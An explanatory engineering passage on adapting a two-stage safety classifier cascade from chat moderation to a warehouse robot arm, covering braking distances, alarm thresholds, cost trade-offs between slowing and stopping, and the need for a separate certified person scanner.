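The second stage takes 2 seconds to check a doubtful case. A chat service can hold back a reply for that long, but an arm moving at 1 m/s travels 2 m before the verdict arrives. The first stage therefore has to slow the arm immediately when raising an alarm. If the arm slows at 2.5 m/s² to a speed of 0.1 m/s, it covers 20 cm while slowing and another 16 cm in the remaining 1.6 seconds, or 36 cm in all. If no verdict has arrived after 2 seconds, the arm should stop.

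The threshold has to change as well. Anthropic's probe sends about 5.5% of chat exchanges to the second stage, and users hardly notice. If the arm handles 1,000 packages a day and 5.5% of them cause a two-second delay, it loses less than two minutes a day. But if the first stage checks a camera image 20 times a second and flags 5.5% of images, it raises about one alarm a second, and the arm will almost never run at full speed. To limit false alarms to one every ten minutes, the first stage could flag only one harmless image in 12,000.

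Slowing and stopping also need separate thresholds, because they delay work by different amounts. Suppose a spill takes two hours to clean up, and either slowing or stopping the arm after an alarm prevents it. Slowing adds a delay of two seconds, so it saves time on average when the chance of a spill is above about 0.03%. A full stop adds two minutes, because a worker has to restart the line, so it saves time only when the chance is above about 1.7%.

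| Part of the cascade | What the company can keep | What it must replace |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | A cheap first stage and a costlier second stage | The link to the arm, which must slow before the verdict |
| First stage | The procedure for training or calibrating it | The chat probe, its weights and its labelled conversations |
| Second stage | A general vision-language model, if the company already uses one | A text-only classifier, and the written policy in the prompt |
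| Threshold | The cost rule and the calibration software | The costs, the calibration data and the threshold itself |
| Fallback | The idea of a mild response before a strong one | Refusals and crisis messages, with slowing, stopping and keeping hold of the load |
| Evidence | The test design and the statistics | Every measured error rate |

For the first stage, the fast detector that Sinha and colleagues built is a better starting point than the chat probe, because it needs only recordings of normal work. They tested it on 1,551 written descriptions of warehouse scenes, which included leaking bleach and colliding forklifts. It was more accurate than GPT-4 once the stored examples covered enough of the normal objects. The test involved no camera or robot arm, so the company would have to repeat it with its own cameras. It could stage 300 hazards in ten hours, at two minutes each, using harmless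 substitutes such as coloured water.

None of this would make the arm safe for people to approach. If the first stage misses someone's hand, the second stage never runs and the arm keeps moving at full speed. A certified scanner should therefore stop the arm whenever a person comes too close, regardless of the cascade's output. The company can then use the cascade to detect spills and damaged packages, where a missed detection leads to a clean-up rather than an injury.
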